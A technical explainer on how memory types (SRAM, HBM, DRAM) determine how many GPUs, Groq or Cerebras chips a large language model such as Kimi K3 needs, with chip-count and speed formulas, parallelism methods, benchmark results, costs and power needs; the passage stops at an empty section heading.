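# How different AI chips hold large models, and where frontier models can run as a result

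## What decides how many chips a large model needs

A large language model consists of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights, and the model multiplies with a good share of them to produce each new piece of text. The multiplication runs on accelerators, chips that specialize in this kind of arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs), a market that Nvidia dominates. Google and Amazon design their own chips, and two smaller companies, Cerebras and Groq, chose more unusual designs (Nvidia now sells Groq's chips). Much the same models can run on all of this hardware, but one large model may need fewer than ten chips of one kind and several thousand of another.

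Memory explains most of that difference. All of a model's weights have to be in memory while it runs, and some chips have several hundred times as much memory as others. The number of chips needed matters to whoever pays for the hardware, and to the AI safety argument that AI systems could not easily spread beyond a few large data centers because few other places have the equipment to run them. The strength of that argument depends on a model's hardware footprint, which is the least equipment that can run one copy at a given speed, number of users and context length (the amount of text the model handles at once). The footprint is measured in chips, racks and kilowatts.

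### What has to fit in memory

Each of a model's weights, or "parameters", takes two bytes at 16-bit precision, one byte at 8-bit and half a byte at 4-bit. A model with 100 billion weights therefore fills 200, 100 or 50 gigabytes. Lowering the precision makes the model somewhat less accurate, but the loss is smaller if the developer applies the rounding during training.

Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models. Most of their layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called "experts", and a small routing step picks a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This reduces arithmetic and memory traffic but not storage, because the next token may need any of the other experts.

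Besides the weights, memory has to hold the KV cache, a stored record of the text so far that saves the machine from recomputing the whole text for every new token. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of requests, and can be about as large as the model itself, according to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). Long texts are now routine. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) collected about 432,000 requests from coding tools for *Cerebras*, a study of that company's hardware for the research firm SemiAnalysis, and found a median input of about 96,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel.

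A request has two stages, which strain the hardware in different ways. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. Each weight fetched from memory serves thousands of tokens, so computing power is the limit. In decode, the model generates the answer one token at a time, and each token has to wait for the previous one. Peake explains in *AI Chip Architectures* that each of these steps requires reading all the weights in use and the full KV cache. At 8 bits per weight, each byte fetched supports only two operations, a multiplication and an addition. According to Xie and colleagues, GPUs are heading towards a balance point, where computing power and memory bandwidth are both fully used, of more than a thousand operations per byte. A GPU that decodes for one user therefore leaves almost all of its computing power idle.

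*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) reports that the 64-bit arithmetic speed of Nvidia's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while memory bandwidth (the number of bytes a chip can read per second) rose only 17-fold. This imbalance matters more for models that reason at length before answering, because all of that reasoning is decode.

### SRAM, HBM and ordinary DRAM

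Three kinds of memory can hold weights and cache: SRAM, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and ordinary DRAM. SRAM is part of the processor and normally uses six transistors for each bit. The other two are both types of DRAM, which is on separate chips and uses one transistor and one capacitor for each bit. HBM chips are stacked right beside the processor, with a very wide connection to it. Ordinary DRAM is further away, in modules on the server's circuit board.

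| | Capacity | Speed | Cost per bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRAM | Hundreds of megabytes on a typical large chip; 44 GB on a whole Cerebras wafer | 21 petabytes per second across that wafer | Highest |
| HBM | 36 GB per stack; 288 GB on a GPU with eight stacks | About 8 terabytes per second on such a GPU | In between |
| Ordinary DRAM | Several terabytes per server | Hundreds of gigabytes per second per server processor | Lowest |

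An SRAM machine, such as Groq's or Cerebras's systems, keeps the weights it is using in SRAM. Current data-center GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are HBM machines. Reading from memory farther from the processor takes more energy as well as more time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* estimates that a read from DRAM takes about a hundred times the energy of a read from on-chip memory.

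*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* reports that the price per gigabyte of HBM has been rising, while that of ordinary DRAM fell by almost half between 2022 and 2025. Ordinary DRAM has since become much more expensive, which led Xie and colleagues to raise their cost estimate for one Cerebras system with 6 terabytes of it from $350,000 to $450,000. HBM also needs advanced packaging to connect it to the processor, and shortages of packaging capacity have repeatedly held back accelerator production.

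SRAM has almost stopped shrinking. For decades, each new manufacturing process fitted more of everything onto a square millimeter, but SRAM barely improved in the two 3-nanometer processes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, presented in 2022. WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reports that in one of them, N3E, an SRAM cell takes up 0.021 square micrometers, the same as in the 5-nanometer generation. Bits&Chips' *Going from N5 to N3, SRAM barely scaled at TSMC* reports that in the other, the cell shrank by 5 percent while overall density rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. The 2-nanometer process raised SRAM density by about 10 percent, to 38 megabits per square millimeter, according to Lapedus's *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*.

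SRAM is hard to shrink because the six transistors in each cell have to match closely, and random differences between neighboring transistors matter more as they get smaller. Logic circuits also became denser by using fewer fins, the ridges of silicon that carry the current, in each transistor. The densest SRAM cells already used only one fin per transistor, so they couldn't shrink this way.

The largest chip that a standard lithography machine can print measures 858 square millimeters. If it contained only SRAM at the 2-nanometer density, it would hold about 4 gigabytes, a ninth of what one HBM stack holds. Cerebras avoids that size limit by using an entire silicon wafer as one chip, but its capacity has also leveled off, going from 18 to 40 to 44 gigabytes over three generations.

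*Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* seems to go too far in concluding that designs with only SRAM are insufficient because language models soon outgrew them. With less memory per chip, a model needs more chips, which raises the cost, but some customers will pay a lot for speed. Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a "fast mode" that it advertised as 2.5 times as fast.

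### Two formulas

Most of the chip counts in this field come down to one division:

Least number of chips = (weights + KV cache) ÷ usable memory per chip, rounded up

Usable memory is somewhat less than the figure on the data sheet, since intermediate results and the serving software take up room. A second division gives the ceiling on speed:

Top decode speed for one user ≈ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

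The weights of a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 200 billion weights at 4 bits each take up 100 gigabytes. Each token uses a tenth of the weights, or 10 gigabytes. With 20 requests running, each with a 2-gigabyte KV cache, the weights and caches together take up 140 gigabytes.

An HBM chip might have 80 usable gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 3 terabytes per second. The model needs 140 gigabytes, so it needs two of these chips. Generating one token for one user requires reading 10 gigabytes of weights and 2 gigabytes of cache. If both chips read their halves at the same time, at a combined 6 terabytes per second, they can generate at most 500 tokens per second for that user.

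The same model needs 350 SRAM chips if each has 0.4 usable gigabytes and 60 terabytes per second of bandwidth. If each chip holds its own part of the model and the chips work one after another, only one chip's bandwidth counts at any moment. Reading the 12 gigabytes then takes 0.2 milliseconds, which limits speed to 5,000 tokens per second. Passing work between chips also takes time. *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras* (Chieng, 2026) gives about 2 microseconds per hop between Cerebras wafers. At that rate, 350 hops would add 0.7 milliseconds and reduce the speed to about 1,100 tokens per second.

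The speed formula sets an upper bound, and how close a real machine gets to it depends largely on the links between its chips. *LIMINAL* (2025), a study of the limits on decode, considers memory capacity, computing power and the delay from synchronizing chips as well as bandwidth. It finds that systems with the HBM of that time level off near 750 tokens per second per user on Llama-405B, a Meta model that uses all of its 405 billion weights for every token.

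Speculative decoding is one common way around the ceiling. A small draft model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield more than one token.

### Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a better example than the largest commercial models, whose developers do not publish their sizes. (Xie and colleagues relay a claim by Elon Musk that Anthropic's Opus has 5 trillion weights.) Anyone can download K3's weights, which came out in July 2026, and several hardware makers and software teams have published figures for the model. Moonshot said it trailed the best proprietary models of that summer but came close to them on many tests.

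The model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for any one token. Nearly every layer has 896 experts and uses 16 of them for each token, plus two that are always on. The maximum context is about a million tokens. At 4 bits, or half a byte, each, the weights would take 1.4 terabytes, but the released files take about 1.55 terabytes, according to hudabey's *Kimi K3 GGUF* (2026), a conversion of the model for other software. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, a page of technical details, helps explain the difference: the 4-bit weights come in groups of 32, each with a shared scale factor, and Moonshot left the attention layers, the always-on experts and some smaller parts at higher precision.

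Kimi K3's KV cache is small for the model's size because only 24 of its 93 layers store data for every token. The other 69 use a form of attention that stores a fixed amount of data per request, however long the text becomes. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), by developers of the serving program SGLang, puts the per-token data at about 27 kilobytes per token, and the fixed state at about 54 megabytes per request on each of eight GPUs. The per-token data therefore takes up about 2.7 gigabytes for a request of 100,000 tokens and about 27 gigabytes for one of a million.

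The higher-precision parts matter more for speed than for storage. Going by the published dimensions, just under half of the 104 billion active weights are in the selected experts, stored at 4 bits, and nearly all the rest are at 16 bits. Generating one token therefore requires reading roughly 135 gigabytes, compared with 52 if every weight took half a byte. Eight current Nvidia GPUs, with a combined memory bandwidth of about 64 terabytes per second, could in theory deliver about 470 tokens per second to one user. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, another serving program, reports 111, and LMSYS reports about 113. Software accounts for part of the shortfall, since LMSYS began at 44 tokens per second and reached 113 by rewriting code. The largest gain came from faster exchanges between the GPUs. With speculative decoding, vLLM reached 331 tokens per second.

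### Splitting a model across chips

A model too big for one chip can be divided in several ways, and the choice determines what kind of network the chips need.

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several chips. The chips read their slices at the same time, so their combined bandwidth gives a single user faster answers. But they have to combine their partial results within every layer, typically twice, before they can continue. Kimi K3 needs close to 190 of these exchanges per token, so even a few microseconds of delay in each adds up. Operators therefore mostly keep tensor parallelism inside one server or one rack with very fast links. Even there, adding chips brings diminishing returns. When vLLM went from 8 GPUs to 16, the speed for one user rose only from 111 to 118 tokens per second.

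Tensor parallelism can also waste memory. It cannot divide the growing part of Kimi K3's cache, so each GPU keeps a complete copy. LMSYS instead gave each of eight GPUs a different share of the token positions, which raised cache capacity from 1.5 million to 12.2 million tokens. In a replay of real coding sessions, output under the usual arrangement collapsed at 16 simultaneous sessions, while output under the LMSYS arrangement was still rising at 48. The KV cache term in the chip-count formula therefore depends partly on software.

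Expert parallelism places whole experts on different chips. In layer after layer, each token's intermediate results travel to the chips that hold the chosen experts and back. Any chip may have to send data to any other, and the pattern changes with every token, so the network needs high bandwidth between all chips. The method suits large numbers of users, whose combined requests use all the experts. It can be slow for each individual user, and the reason, according to vLLM, is network bandwidth.

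Pipeline parallelism gives each chip or group of chips, called a stage, its own layers of the model. Only a few vectors of intermediate results pass from one stage to the next. For Kimi K3, this is well under a megabyte per token, compared with the 135 gigabytes that the chips read from their own memory. Ordinary Ethernet can carry the traffic between stages, so the chips don't need a fast network between them. But only one stage at a time works on a single user's token, so that user doesn't benefit from the stages' combined memory bandwidth. Xie and colleagues point out that keeping 16 stages busy also takes at least 16 groups of requests in progress, each needing memory for its own KV cache.

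Operators often mix these methods. For prefill, LMSYS split Kimi K3 into eight pipeline stages and fed long prompts through them in chunks. The machines did 91 percent of the communication between stages while computing the next chunk, and peak output was about 1.7 times that of a mix of tensor and expert parallelism.

### Loading a model and serving it at a profit

Serving many users at once makes use of the idle computing power in decode, because one reading of the weights then produces a token for each user. But every user waits longer for each token, because each step must also read everyone's cache and, in a mixture-of-experts model, nearly all the experts. The industry measures speed in tokens per second per user and total output in tokens per second per chip. On Kimi K3, LMSYS measured a total of 2,633 tokens per second per GPU at the extreme that favors total output. At the extreme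 that favors speed, it measured more than 86 tokens per second per user, with a much lower total.

The invented model from earlier shows why this trade-off favors big installations. Its two HBM chips have 160 usable gigabytes, enough for the weights and 30 requests. Reading all of that memory once takes about 27 milliseconds, so each user gets 37.5 tokens per second and the pair produces 1,125 in total. Four chips still hold just one copy of the weights, which leaves room for 110 requests. Assuming the links keep up, each user still gets 37.5 tokens per second, but the total rises to 4,125, almost four times the output from twice the chips.

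Published hardware requirements for the same model can differ widely because some give the minimum needed to run it and others give what is needed to run it efficiently. According to vLLM, Kimi K3 "can barely fit" on one server with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs, which is the minimum for loading the model and serving a modest number of users. The launch announcement, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends 64 or more accelerators with fast links between them. This recommendation is about efficiency, which affects the cost of producing each token. That cost matters to a company that sells access to the model, but a research group, a government office or a thief who wants one working copy may care only about the minimum.

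## GPUs: from one eight-chip server to a full rack

Nvidia sells its data-center GPUs mainly in sets of eight, which companies such as Dell and Supermicro build into servers, and in a rack called NVL72, which connects 72 GPUs with very fast links. AMD, Nvidia's main rival, sells GPUs for eight-chip servers and is preparing its own rack.

### Memory per GPU, per server and per rack

The H100, Nvidia's leading chip when ChatGPT appeared, has 80 gigabytes of HBM. Later GPUs have much more:

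| GPU | Memory per GPU | Server with 8 GPUs | Rack with 72 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB | 0.64 TB | none |
| Nvidia B200 | 192 GB | 1.5 TB | about 13.5 TB (GB200 NVL72) |
| Nvidia B300 | 288 GB | 2.3 TB | about 20 TB (GB300 NVL72) |
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 2.3 TB | about 20 TB (Vera Rubin NVL72) |
| AMD MI355X | 288 GB | 2.3 TB | none |
| AMD MI455X | 432 GB | none | about 31 TB (Helios) |

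The weights of Kimi K3, at about 1.55 terabytes, would fill 20 H100s, which means three servers. They fit on six B300s.

Nvidia's newest GPU, Rubin, has no more memory than the B300 but reads it much faster. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives a bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for the B300. The finished product may be a little slower, since vLLM (2026) put Rubin at about 2.4 times the bandwidth of the GB200, or roughly 19 terabytes per second. By the speed formula, eight Rubin GPUs could deliver 1,100 to 1,300 tokens per second to a single user of Kimi K3, while eight B300s could deliver about 470.

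Rubin can also work with weights stored at about 3 bits each. Each weight becomes a 3-bit index into a table of eight values, and every block of 512 weights has its own table. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* calculates that this would shrink Kimi K3 from about 1,490 to 1,090 gigabytes, so the weights would fit on four Rubin GPUs instead of six. The loss of accuracy would depend on how well the table values match the model's weights and on whether the developer trains the model for the format.

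AMD's MI355X has as much memory as Nvidia's B300 (NAND Research, *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*). AMD's Helios rack would have 50% more memory than Nvidia's rack, but it is late. In *InferenceX v2*, Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) expected only samples and small numbers of Helios racks in 2026, and the first production use by the second quarter of 2027. In *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (July 2026), Shan, Nishball and Xie described the start of production as "ramp hell".

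### What one server can do

A server with eight B300s has 2,304 gigabytes of memory. At 4 bits per weight plus scale factors, a model with a trillion weights takes up about 530 gigabytes, less than a quarter of that. A model with 4 trillion weights would fit, but with little room for a KV cache. If Musk is right that Opus has 5 trillion weights, it would need about 2.7 terabytes in this format, and therefore two servers. In Rubin's 3-bit format, it would take up just under 2 terabytes and fit on NVIDIA's eight-GPU Rubin server, the HGX Rubin NVL8.

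The eight GPUs in a B200 server have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, slightly too little for Kimi K3's weights. The smallest systems that can run K3 are therefore two B200 servers or one B300 server, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a blog post by Umans, a company that sells access to the model. Umans offered K3 from the day of its release without any agreement with Moonshot.

Splitting K3 across two B200 servers also made it slow at first. The connection between the servers was too slow for tensor parallelism, so SemiAnalysis used pipeline parallelism, which vLLM could not yet combine with speculative decoding.

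On a B300 server, each GPU has about 94 gigabytes left after loading its share of K3's weights. SemiAnalysis found that this leaves room for a KV cache of 3.25 million tokens. Coding agents fill it quickly because they work through a programming task in many steps, and each step adds to the text that the model has to keep in its cache.

SemiAnalysis built AgentX to measure performance on this kind of work by replaying recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes an initial collection of 393 sessions from SemiAnalysis's own staff, with the content anonymized. In the Kimi K3 runs, the median session had 65 turns, and the median turn had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. Nearly all of the input repeats earlier turns, so a machine that still has the cache can skip most of the prefill.

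On one B300 server, total output rose until eight sessions were running at once. With more sessions, the cache overflowed and the server had to discard text that it soon needed again. The share of input it took from the cache fell below 10 percent, when 95 percent was possible. LMSYS's method of dividing the cache among the GPUs should raise the eight-session limit considerably.

A single server falls short of a full rack more in how many users it can serve than in how fast it serves each one. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar* estimates that one server can handle about nine coding sessions at 57 tokens per second per user, about six at 105, and about two at 154. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* includes results at up to 200 tokens per second per user. Nine sessions may be plenty for a small research group, but they are far too few for a company with millions of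 customers.

### Why providers use whole racks

The main difference between a rack and nine separate servers is the network. In an NVL72 rack, each GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to any other over Nvidia's NVLink connections. Between ordinary servers, each GPU typically gets 50 to 100 gigabytes per second. With separate servers, expert parallelism therefore works well only among the eight GPUs within each server.

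Spreading the experts across more GPUs saves a lot of memory traffic. When a model serves many users, each GPU reads nearly all of its weights at each step. Patel and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, which has about 670 billion weights. If 32 GPUs share one copy, each reads about 21 billion weights per step. If the same GPUs are split among four servers that each hold a full copy, each GPU reads about 84 billion. Sharing one copy therefore leaves more bandwidth for reading the users' KV caches.

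A rack also has far more room for those caches. A B300 server has about 0.75 terabytes left after loading Kimi K3, while a GB300 rack with one copy has about 19. The rack has nine times as many GPUs but more than 25 times as much cache space, so it can handle much larger batches.

Extra memory also helped in measurements on other models. The GB300 rack, which has 50 percent more memory per GPU than the GB200 rack, produced up to 2.83 times as many tokens per GPU on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion weights, according to SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar*. Its GPUs are also faster at 4-bit arithmetic, which may explain part of the gain. Quilici and colleagues compared single servers on the same model and found that eight B300s had room for about 43 million tokens of cache, nearly twice the 22 million on eight B200s, because the weights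 take up the same space on both and leave the extra memory for cache.

Operators usually divide the rack's 72 GPUs into groups, some for prefill and some for decode, instead of running one copy of a model across all of them. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, some of the best GB300 setups used groups of 32 GPUs for decode.

The rack's advantage disappears when each user wants fast answers. Patel and colleagues found that at 60 tokens per second per user, each GPU in a GB200 rack produced almost three times as many tokens as a B200 in a separate server. At 130 tokens per second per user, there was almost no difference, and the rack cost more per token. Fast answers require small batches, which send too few tokens between GPUs to fill even the slower network.

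SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Chip comparison* shows the same pattern for Kimi K3's trillion-weight predecessors. At the slowest of three speeds, the GB300 rack handled about 1,330 requests at once and produced about three times as many tokens per megawatt as a B300 server handling 22. At the two higher speeds, the two systems produced about the same number of tokens per megawatt.

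### How much better the newer GPUs are

These figures come from InferenceX, a public benchmark that SemiAnalysis reruns as chips and software change. For each system, it varies the number of simultaneous requests and records the speed for each user and the total output per GPU. The older tests use random text of fixed lengths, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out, and do not reuse cached text. Nvidia and AMD provide machines, and their engineers help with the settings, so the results show what well-tuned systems can do.

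In early 2026, SemiAnalysis used this method to compare the GB300 rack with H100s on DeepSeek R1. The H100s also had the main software improvements, including separate prefill and decode, experts spread across many GPUs, and a form of speculative decoding. Xie and colleagues report that the rack produced 20 times as many tokens per GPU as the H100s at 40 tokens per second per user, and 100 times as many at 120.

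These ratios compare total output at a given speed, so they don't mean that any user gets answers 100 times as fast. Part of the larger ratio comes from the rack's use of lower-precision 4-bit arithmetic, which the H100 does not support. When both systems used 8-bit arithmetic, the maximum ratio was 65, according to Patel and colleagues. The newer GPUs also cost more, and their advantage per dollar was 9.7 times at 40 tokens per second and 65 times at 116.

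The ratio is probably so large because the H100s were close to their top speed, where each chip serves very few users. SemiAnalysis makes this point about a later comparison, in which Rubin's lead over the GB300 jumped at the highest speed the GB300 could reach.

On AgentX, the gaps between recent Nvidia systems are much smaller. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* lists these results from August 2026, all at 50 tokens per second per user:

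| System | Tokens per second per GPU | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 8,047 | $0.08 |
| B300 servers | 6,083 | $0.10 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 4,579 | $0.11 |
| B200 servers | 3,976 | $0.12 |
| AMD MI355X servers | 1,622 | $0.26 |

The totals include input tokens, most of which came from the cache, so they look high compared with figures that count only output. The GB300 rack was only 32 percent ahead of the B300. This may be because each request should go to the GPUs that already hold its cache, and Quilici and colleagues say the program that directs this traffic can become the bottleneck in a rack.

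Software also accounts for much of AMD's poor result. With AMD's own serving program, ATOM, the MI355X produced more output per dollar than the GB300 rack for requests that took 40 to 60 seconds.

Older Nvidia chips have the same problem. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* lists the GB300 rack at 11,814 tokens per second per chip at 107 tokens per second per user, evidently after more tuning. The H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, reached 70 tokens per second per chip. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes this 169-fold difference partly to the fact that nobody had written the code K3 needs to run well on the older chips. An organization with a stock of old GPUs and good engineers could probably do much better.

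Estimates of Rubin's lead vary even more:

- The cloud company CoreWeave tested an early Rubin rack on DeepSeek R1. SemiAnalysis compared the results with its own and found about twice the output per megawatt of a GB300 rack at up to 100 tokens per second per user, and about four times at 200.
- vLLM reported 7.8 times the output per GPU of a GB200 rack on AgentX.
- For Nvidia, Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, claimed up to 30 times the output per megawatt of a GB300 rack on agent tasks.
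- In November, Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reported a gain of more than 10 times per watt over the previous generation on MLPerf, an industry benchmark.

The highest number is the vendor's own "up to" figure, so it is a poor guide to typical use. By late November, InferenceX had its own Rubin results. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that only Rubin beat Amazon's Trainium3 on cost.

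### Making GPUs faster for one user

GPUs serving a single user usually run far below the speed their memory would allow. To generate a token with GLM-5, a model with 744 billion weights from the Chinese company Z.ai, GPUs read only about 21 gigabytes at 4 bits. Eight B200s can read 64 terabytes per second, so in theory they could generate about 3,000 tokens per second. The best conventional result on any GPU system, with prompts of 8,000 tokens, was 181 tokens per second.

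Most of the lost time goes to overhead. Serving software normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, one after another. Each kernel has to start, fetch its data, write its results back to HBM and finish before the next can begin. This overhead is small compared with the useful work when the batch is large, but it takes up most of the time when there is only one user. New GPUs don't help much, because the delay before HBM starts to deliver data has not improved, even though bandwidth doubles or triples with each generation.

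TileRT, an open-source program, avoids this by turning the whole decode stage into a single kernel that stays on the GPUs. While some parts of each chip calculate, others fetch the next weights or exchange data with other GPUs, and intermediate results can stay in on-chip memory. The GPUs can also do different tasks. In GLM-5.1's attention layers, one of the eight GPUs selects the relevant earlier tokens, and the other seven do the rest.

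SemiAnalysis measured TileRT on eight B200s at 340 tokens per second for one user with 8,000-token prompts, and 494 with 1,000-token prompts. Both speeds are about 1.9 times the best conventional results, even though TileRT ran the model at 8 bits and its competitors used 4. The previous record for the longer prompts was set on a 72-GPU rack, so a high speed for one user doesn't require a large machine.

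Memory bandwidth still limits how fast GPUs can generate tokens. With GLM-5 at 8 bits, they have to read about 42 gigabytes per token, which limits eight B200s to roughly 1,500 tokens per second without speculative decoding. A model that uses all of its 70 billion weights for every token would be limited to about 900. Customers who want higher speeds need SRAM machines, including Nvidia's own Groq 3 LPX, or systems that combine GPUs with other chips.

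TileRT is fast, but as of August each decode server could handle only one request at a time, and other servers had to do the prefill. A conventional GB300 setup handling 12 requests at once gave each user 154 tokens per second and produced about 50 percent more total tokens per GPU than TileRT. TileRT also needs a lot of new engineering for each model design. Its public version supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, though Xiaomi already used TileRT for a fast version of its own model. However, an operator can switch the same GPUs between fast and ordinary service within hours, which is impossible with a separate set of specialized chips.

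### Who can buy GPUs and where they can run

Anyone with enough money can buy or rent these GPUs if they are in stock and the law allows it. US export rules restrict sales to China and some other countries. Nvidia and AMD sell through many server makers and cloud companies. Even Google, which designs its own TPUs, planned to rent out Vera Rubin racks, according to *What's next in Google AI infrastructure* (Vahdat and Lohmeyer, 2026).

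A server with eight Nvidia GPUs costs roughly half a million dollars, according to a comparison by Xie and colleagues. Patel and colleagues put the cost of a GB200 rack at about $3.3 million. Renting is much cheaper for short periods. SemiAnalysis lists a retail price of $3 per GPU per hour for the B300, so eight of them cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year.

SemiAnalysis runs its benchmarks on more than 1,000 chips, including some workstation GPUs, with about 2 megawatts of power. That is a little under 2 kilowatts per chip, which would put an eight-GPU server at about 15 kilowatts and a 72-GPU rack at about 140 kilowatts. Nvidia rates its eight-B300 server at about 14 kilowatts.

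An eight-GPU server draws about 15 kilowatts, roughly as much as two home car chargers. Some versions are cooled by fans, so they can go into an ordinary server room with a strong enough power supply and air conditioning. A full rack draws almost ten times as much power, 140 kilowatts, in the space of a large wardrobe and needs liquid cooling. At the flow rate that Xie and colleagues give for the GB200 rack, this takes about 210 liters of coolant per minute. The coolant can enter at up to 45°C, so in many climates the building doesn't need chillers for much of the year, but it still needs pipes, pumps and a very large electrical connection for a single rack.

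## Groq's chips: hundreds or thousands for one model

Almost any current model fits in one rack of GPUs, and many fit in one server, but a large model needs several racks of Groq's chips because they have no HBM. Groq, founded in 2016 by former Google chip engineer Jonathan Ross, keeps the weights, the KV cache and all intermediate results in SRAM on the processor. The data sheet for its first chip (Groq, 2024) lists 230 megabytes of SRAM with a bandwidth of up to 80 terabytes per second. Nvidia's much newer B300 has a tenth of that bandwidth but more than a thousand times the memory.

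Hundreds of chips running one model can easily wait on each other long enough to lose the time that fast memory saves. Groq tried to avoid this by scheduling every calculation and data transfer before the model starts to run.

### Scheduling one chip

*Think Fast* (Abts, Ross and colleagues, 2020) described the chip, which Groq first called a tensor streaming processor and later a language processing unit (LPU). Groq designed it before large language models dominated the field. The paper's main test was ResNet-50, an image-recognition model with about 25 million weights, which fits on a single chip. The chip classified 20,400 images per second, processing them one at a time.

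A GPU consists of many similar cores, each with its own arithmetic and control circuits. Groq's engineers instead sorted the circuits by function into vertical strips. Of these, 88 contain only memory, and others multiply matrices, do simpler arithmetic or rearrange data. Data moves sideways across the strips in streams. To add two lists of numbers, two memory strips each put one list on a stream, an arithmetic strip adds the numbers as they pass, and another memory strip stores the result.

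This works only if both lists reach the arithmetic strip in the same clock cycle. A conventional chip can't guarantee that, because the time a read takes depends on whether a cache (a small, fast store of recently used data) already holds the data and whether another part of the chip is using the same memory. Groq left out the caches and the circuits that settle such conflicts, so every instruction takes a known number of cycles. The compiler, the program that translates a model into instructions for the chip, can then calculate where each piece of data will be in each cycle. If data would arrive too early, the compiler inserts an instruction to wait between one nanosecond and 65 microseconds.

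### Keeping hundreds of chips in step

Abts, Kimmell and colleagues extended the schedule to many chips in *A Software-defined Tensor Streaming Multiprocessor for Large-scale Machine Learning* (2022). This is hard because every chip has its own clock, and no two clocks run at exactly the same rate.

Each chip therefore keeps a counter that restarts about every 250 cycles. Two neighboring chips measure how long a signal takes to travel between them, which is about 217 cycles within a server. One chip then adjusts its counter, allowing for this delay, until it matches the other's. These pairs form a tree that links all the chips, giving the whole machine a common time. During long calculations, all the chips pause at scheduled points, and those whose clocks have run fast wait slightly longer.

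The chips connect directly to one another, without separate switches, and can pass on data meant for other chips. When two transfers in an ordinary network need the same link at the same moment, the hardware has to detect the conflict and reroute some of the traffic, which takes an unpredictable amount of time. Groq's compiler finds such conflicts in advance and gives one of the transfers a different path. The schedule also fixes when each chip sends and receives data, so the chips don't have to request it from each other.

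A fixed schedule leaves no time for resending damaged data, so the links carry extra bits that let the receiving chip repair simple errors. After a serious error, the machine repeats the whole calculation. Each rack also has a spare server, since a machine with more chips has more failures.

In this design, 264 chips with a combined 60 gigabytes or so of SRAM can reach each other in at most three hops. The largest possible machine has 10,440 chips in 145 racks, with a little over 2 terabytes of SRAM in total.

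The method suits models whose data always takes the same route. Mixture-of-experts models are harder to run this way because the choice of experts depends on the token, but Groq was running one by early 2024.

### 576 chips against one GPU server

That model was Mixtral 8x7B, from the French company Mistral, with about 47 billion weights. In *Groq Inference Tokenomics*, Patel and Nishball (2024) counted 576 chips, in eight racks of nine servers with eight chips each. Groq used an installation of the same size for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which has 70 billion weights, according to The Next Platform's *Groq Says It Can Deploy 1 Million AI Inference Chips*. To fit 576 chips into eight racks, Groq also used the spare servers.

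Each chip has 230 megabytes of SRAM, so 576 chips have about 132 gigabytes. Llama 2's weights take up 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, which would fill 305 chips. The remaining memory was available for the KV cache, intermediate results and the program, which also has to be stored in SRAM.

A GPU server of the time had eight H100s with 640 gigabytes of HBM, almost five times the on-chip memory of Groq's eight racks. Patel and Nishball noted that a single H100 could hold Mixtral and serve a few users, and that two had enough memory for large batches. Groq's machine also needed 144 ordinary processors with 144 terabytes of DRAM, while an eight-GPU server needs two processors.

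In return, Groq's machine was fast, generating more than 300 tokens per second with Llama 2 70B in a demonstration for The Next Platform. If the chips worked one after another at the data sheet's 80 terabytes per second, the speed formula would give a limit of about 1,100 tokens per second. But Abts and colleagues give only about 20 terabytes per second for the streams that connect memory and arithmetic, which lowers the limit to just under 300. Groq probably exceeded that limit by splitting each layer across several chips.

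Ross told The Next Platform that a typical GPU setup would manage 10 to 30 tokens per second. That describes GPUs serving many users at once. Patel and Nishball estimate that eight H100s can generate about 280 tokens per second per user when operators tune them for speed, and up to 420 with speculative decoding. Their figures are for Mixtral, which uses less than a third of its weights for each token, so it is easier to run fast than Llama 2.

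Groq also claimed to use 1 to 3 joules per token, compared with 10 to 30 for GPUs. This can only be true when the machine serves many users at once. At the data sheet's average of 185 watts per chip, 576 chips draw about 107 kilowatts, so serving a single user at 300 tokens per second would use more than 350 joules per token. To reach 3 joules per token, the machine would have to serve about 120 such users at the same time.

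### Cheap chips in an expensive machine

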